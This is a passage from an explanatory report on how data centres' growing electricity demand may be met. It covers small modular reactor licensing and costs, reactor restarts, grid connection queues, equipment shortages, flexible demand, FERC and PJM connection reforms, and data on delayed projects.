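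The 45 GW also includes some very ambitious plans. Deep Fission, a start-up, announced reactors for 12.5 GW of data centres and other large users. If the agency counted all of it, that would be more than half of the increase since 2024. Meta's agreements are more specific and total over 6 GW, but they include power from existing reactors. Construction figures are firmer, but they are a poor guide to SMRs because they cover reactors of all sizes. Builders started work on over 12 GW of reactors in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

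US licensing sped up in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a reactor's construction and, under the usual two-step process, later its operation. In 2026 it approved construction of the country's first SMR, at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). On 9 November it issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical works in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). This was the year's third construction permit for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026).

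The Texas plant matters to data centres because Amazon is backing another project with the same design. The Texas plant will supply 320 MW of power and steam to the chemical works, but it needs an operating licence before anyone can load fuel, according to Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026). Amazon's project, Cascade, is near Richland in Washington state and could grow to 960 MW. Amazon has the right to buy the output of the first 320 MW. But the developer, Energy Northwest, had not applied for a construction permit by 30 November, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).

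If Energy Northwest applied in early 2027 and the review took 18 months, as it did for Dow, construction could begin in mid-2028. If construction then took three to five years, the agency's range for an SMR, the plant would open between 2031 and 2033. That is early enough for the 2030–2035 period, but it leaves little time to learn from the first plant before starting the next. A 320 MW plant produces about 2.5 TWh a year, so producing 100 TWh a year would take about 40 such plants.

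### The dispute over cost and safety

Supporters of SMRs can point out that meeting nearly all of a data centre's demand in every hour with wind, solar and batteries costs over 120 dollars per megawatt-hour in the United States. The agency's global average for new nuclear power is 90 dollars, so a small reactor could cost a third more than that and still compete. Supporters also expect factory production to reduce costs as more reactors are ordered, and technology companies have the money to help pay for the first, most expensive units.

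However, the 90-dollar average is weak evidence for SMRs because it also covers large reactors, including those in countries that build them more cheaply than the United States does. Small reactors also lack the savings that come with size, and factories can make up for this only if customers order many units of the same design. But the present agreements cover many competing designs. In *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, Young (2026) found that the new permit had raised hopes, but that costs were still high and some projects were troubled.

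Critics of the Texas approval objected to "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date", as Udinmwen reported in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (2026). A two-step process lets a company start building before the regulator has settled every detail, which saves time but risks costly changes later. The recent permits are good evidence that US regulators can move quickly, but they don't yet show that companies can build the reactors on time or at a competitive price.

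### Restarting closed reactors

Restarting a closed reactor is cheaper and quicker than building a new one, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition. Microsoft has agreed to buy about 835 MW from Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, aims to restart in 2027. The unit would produce 6.6 TWh a year at 90% output.

Most of the firm nuclear contracts involve plants that are already running. Amazon, for example, has agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Unless such a contract pays for upgrades or a longer operating life, it adds no electricity to the grid, and other customers have to find another source for the power the data centres take.

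## Grid delays: connection queues, transmission lines and transformers

In *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. In the Base Case, total capacity grows from 97 GW in 2024 to 226 GW in 2030, and a fifth of that growth is about 26 GW. Data centres use about 48% of their capacity on average, so that much capacity would consume roughly 110 TWh a year. If all of it opened after 2030, data centre consumption in 2030 would be more than a tenth lower than the agency projects.

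The IEA also refers to capacity on its website, but in the report's executive summary it describes "planned data centre projects" as at risk. The two are equivalent only if the delayed projects are of average size. If nine projects are 50 MW each and a tenth is 1,000 MW, a delay to the largest affects 10% of the projects but 69% of the capacity. In a later chapter, the agency attributes the same one-fifth to a wider set of problems, including slow permits and late delivery of power plants. The capacity version is the safest to quote because it comes with a description of the analysis.

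The agency looked at where developers plan to build, and at congestion, grid policies and connection times, then drew up several scenarios for how many data centres would connect late. The report contains only the overall result, not the scenarios, the range of their results, or how late a connection must be to count as delayed. Its methodological annex covers only electricity demand. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the estimate or tell whether one-fifth is a middle value or a cautious one.

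### Connection queues

Before a large data centre can draw power, the grid operator has to study its effect on the network, and often has to build new equipment. Projects wait in a connection queue until this is done. The IEA collected these waiting times for its 2025 report:

| Place | Time in queue |
|---|---|
| United States | 1–3 years |
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| California | 3 years |
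| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| Italy | under 3 years |
| Kanto (the Tokyo region) | more than 5 years |
| Malaysia | under 3 years |
| Queensland, Australia | more than 2 years |
| Dublin | paused until 2030 |

Several of these figures are upper limits, though the agency calls them averages. Some come from its own survey and others from trade publications, so small differences between countries mean little. The long waits are still several times as long as the one to two years it takes to build a data centre.

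The entry for Dublin is out of date. Ireland never formally banned new data centre connections, but in 2021 its Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told grid operators to offer them only where they suited the needs of the electricity system. The criteria were so strict that they amounted to a moratorium, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. In December 2025 the CRU adopted a new policy that replaces the 2021 instruction and applies to all new applications, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

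Grid operators must now check each proposed site for network congestion instead of judging a whole region. The developer has to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the maximum power the data centre may draw. Within six years, new Irish renewable projects must also cover at least 80% of the data centre's annual consumption. For a steady load of 100 MW, that is about 700 GWh a year, which some 270 MW of wind turbines could supply if they averaged 30% of their maximum output.

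A Dublin project can therefore apply again but may still wait a long time. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and account for about half of metered consumption in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*.

### Congestion and speculative applications

Processing connection requests faster helps only where the grid has spare capacity. On a congested grid, the lines can't carry all the power that customers want from the cheapest plants, so the operator pays some plants to produce less and others, closer to the customers, to produce more. Between 2019 and 2022, the cost of these payments tripled in Germany, Great Britain and the United States, and rose sixfold in the Netherlands. It fell in 2023, but only because gas became cheaper. The amount of electricity affected, which is a better measure of how full the lines are, kept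 rising in Germany and Great Britain.

Many applications are for data centres that nobody will build. Developers apply in several places when they don't know which grid will connect them first, and each application lengthens the queue for everyone else. In the United Kingdom, about 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In the IEA's Base Case, data centre capacity in all of Europe grows by only 11 GW between 2024 and 2030, so most of the British proposals must be speculative, duplicated or planned for much later.

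Accepted projects can also hold capacity they don't need. Once a grid operator accepts a request, it reserves that capacity under contract and can't sell it to anyone else. Data centres often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, because they fill up with servers gradually. In much of the United States and Western Europe, a data centre has paid for its own link while all customers have shared the cost of upgrades to the wider grid, which gives developers little reason to ask for less.

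In February 2026 the IEA estimated that more than 2,500 GW of projects were stalled in connection queues worldwide. That total, sometimes quoted in discussions of AI, also includes renewables and storage, and is more than ten times the data centre capacity expected in 2030. Delays to the supply projects in the queue also affect data centres, because about half of the growth in their electricity supply was expected to come from renewables.

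### Transmission lines, transformers and cables

Relieving congestion usually means building new lines, which takes four to eight years in advanced economies and two to four in emerging ones. If an advanced economy began planning a line in April 2025, when the IEA published its report, the line would open between 2029 and 2033. Most of the lines that could help data centres due before 2030 were therefore already in preparation.

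Permitting is still the main cause of delay, but equipment has also become a serious obstacle. Power lines run at high voltage to reduce losses, and transformers lower the voltage for customers. Manufacturers' backlog of transformer orders rose by over 15% in both 2022 and 2023 and by over 30% in 2024, a total increase of at least 70% in three years.

Large power transformers take up to four years to arrive and cables two to three, about twice as long as in 2021, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, a summary of its 2025 transmission study. Direct-current cables, which carry power over long distances, take more than five years. Adjusted for inflation, transformers cost about 75% more than in 2019 and cables nearly twice as much.

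Manufacturers are adding capacity, but a new cable factory takes three to four years to build. Transformers also need a special steel that makes up about a fifth of their cost, and its price doubled between 2021 and 2023. Skilled workers are another limit. About 8 million people build, maintain and run the world's grids, and the IEA expects the industry to need at least 1.5 million more by 2030.

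The IEA said the shortages had worsened by April 2026. In June, an IEA presentation still listed transformers, grid connections and new lines among the main obstacles, alongside gas turbines and computer memory.

### Building where the grid has room

A developer can avoid the longest queues by building elsewhere. This works well for AI training, because a model in training doesn't have to respond to users within milliseconds. Grid operators can help by publishing maps of spare capacity on their networks.

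Developers have mostly kept building near existing data centres, where they find fast internet connections, experienced workers and helpful local policies. Half of the US capacity under development in 2024 was in markets that already had more than 1 GW. Northern Virginia had over 5 GW installed and another 3 GW on the way, despite its seven-year connection queue. New clusters were appearing around Las Vegas and El Paso, where land and renewable power are cheap.

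By June 2026, 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. This suggests that few developers will move to remote areas simply because the grid there has room. It doesn't prove that they are ignoring the advice, because cities of that size include El Paso and Las Vegas. A single gigawatt-scale project can also use up the spare capacity that attracted it.

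### Flexible demand

Engineers design grids for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves much of the capacity idle the rest of the time. The IEA tested how many data centres existing grids could supply if those centres drew less power during peak hours. Using ten years of weather data, it counted new data centre capacity as feasible if it didn't raise the system's peak demand. In the United States, the grid could supply up to 70 GW of new capacity if operators reduced their use of grid power 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. That would cover all additions in the Base Case to 2035, apart from data centres that companies run for their own use. In China, reducing use 0.2% of the time would be enough.

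The cuts are usually short and partial. A typical period of stress lasts three to five hours, during a heatwave or cold spell, and the grid can usually still supply part of the load. More than half of a data centre's normal supply is available in 80% of stress hours, and about four-fifths is available in 50% of stress hours. The average cut is around 30%, and over a year the data centre loses only 0.3% of its grid electricity.

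For a data centre with a steady load of 100 MW, that is about 2,600 MWh a year. If it stops some of its AI servers during those hours, it needs extra servers to make up the lost work. The IEA puts the cost at about $700 per MWh shifted, which is roughly what the servers cost per MWh they use, assuming a price of $30,000 per kilowatt and a life of five years. The total comes to $1.8 million a year, compared with about $70 million for the data centre's electricity at the average US industrial price. Most large operators say they would pay more for faster access to the grid, so cost alone shouldn't rule this out.

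Batteries can also cover the gap, and the agency estimates that they cost less than 100 dollars per megawatt-hour if they run about 300 charging cycles a year. At 50 cycles, a battery costs about as much per megawatt-hour as idling the servers, and it would be used only about 22 times to cover 88 hours of grid stress. The battery is therefore cheaper only if it also earns money on ordinary days, for example by storing cheap solar power for the evening. A 50 MW battery would be powerful enough for the 100 MW data centre in about four out of five stress hours. In the rest, the operator would have to run backup generators or reduce computing.

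Practical difficulties are a bigger obstacle than cost to making data centres' use of grid power more flexible. Companies that rent space to other firms don't control the servers' workloads, and some computing can't be delayed. Noise and air pollution rules limit the use of diesel generators. Thermal storage can shift some of the power used for cooling, but cooling is only 10–30% of a data centre's load. Existing projects are mostly small. Google's battery at a Belgian site, one of the agency's examples, can supply 2.75 MW for two hours. The agency notes that nobody has yet developed this kind of flexibility at the scale required.

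The 70 GW estimate concerns peak demand across a whole electricity system, whereas many delays arise because a particular line or substation is full. A data centre in Northern Virginia may need a new line even if the wider system has enough power. Electric cars, factories and air conditioning will also compete for the same spare capacity. The IEA says that grids will still need reinforcement and new plants for peak hours, and that flexibility mainly shortens the wait.

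Under a non-firm connection agreement, the customer connects sooner, and in return the operator may limit its supply when the grid is under strain. The IEA estimates that such agreements could make room for 750 to 900 GW of the projects in the world's queues. Better use of existing lines could make room for another 450 to 700 GW, for example by letting them carry more power when cool weather keeps the wires from overheating. These totals include power plants and storage as well as data centres.

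### New connection rules

The United States has been rewriting its rules since October 2025, when the energy secretary told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider reforms for customers that need more than 20 MW. In December FERC ordered changes at PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. The order allows some data centres with on-site power plants to use temporary non-firm service while they wait for grid upgrades, according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

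In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and five other regional operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. It asked them to address issues including faster studies, fair sharing of costs, and services for flexible customers. The orders did not themselves change any rules, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

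PJM had also planned to cut power during shortages to large customers that hadn't brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). Ireland's regulator can impose a similar requirement nationally, but in the United States that authority is split between federal and state governments.

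By mid-November, five of the six operators had submitted reforms, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexibility, customers that bring their own generation, and making costs clearer, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

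A one-year study would be a big improvement where projects wait several years, and studying supply and demand together should show where a new plant would avoid a grid upgrade. But with a quicker study, the developer may simply learn sooner that the site needs a line that takes another four to eight years to build. Stricter financial commitments would also help, by removing weak projects from the queue. The IEA recommends long-term contracts, minimum payments for reserved capacity and penalties for withdrawing. These measures favour large technology companies, which can afford the deposits more easily than small developers.

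### How many projects are late

Actual delays already exceed one-fifth, though the grid is not the only cause. Currence, an energy data firm, tracks 777 announced data centres of more than 50 MW. Over a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its completion date, and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects, as Patrizio reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026). Currence expected 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late.

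The firm's other figures imply an even higher share. About 16 GW was due to open in 2026, but by July only 5 GW was visibly under construction. Large data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so if the other 11 GW had not started, nearly 70% of the year's capacity would open late.

These figures aren't a direct test of the IEA's estimate, which covers data centres of all sizes up to 2030 and only delays caused by the grid. Currence covers large projects and counts every kind of delay, including construction problems and projects that were never realistic. Its sample is drawn from the roughly 190 GW that developers have announced since 2024. The IEA's one-fifth is a share of the much smaller growth in its Base Case, so many announced projects can be delayed without reducing the IEA's total. Despite the missed dates, data centres' electricity use grew about as fast in 2025 as the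 IEA had projected.

Other obstacles have grown since the agency made its estimate. Shortages of skilled workers and equipment, together with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by large technology companies (Martucci, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, 2026). After the US midterm elections in November 2026, the analytics firm Orennia judged that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026). A developer who loses a local planning dispute may also be waiting for a transformer, so it is difficult to assign each delay to a single cause.

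Better records of project delays may become available. In October the US Department of Energy urged continuous tracking of whether each large project enters service or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled", as Howland reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). The department mainly wants to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them. If operators also recorded the reason for each delay, analysts could measure how much of the delay is due to the grid.
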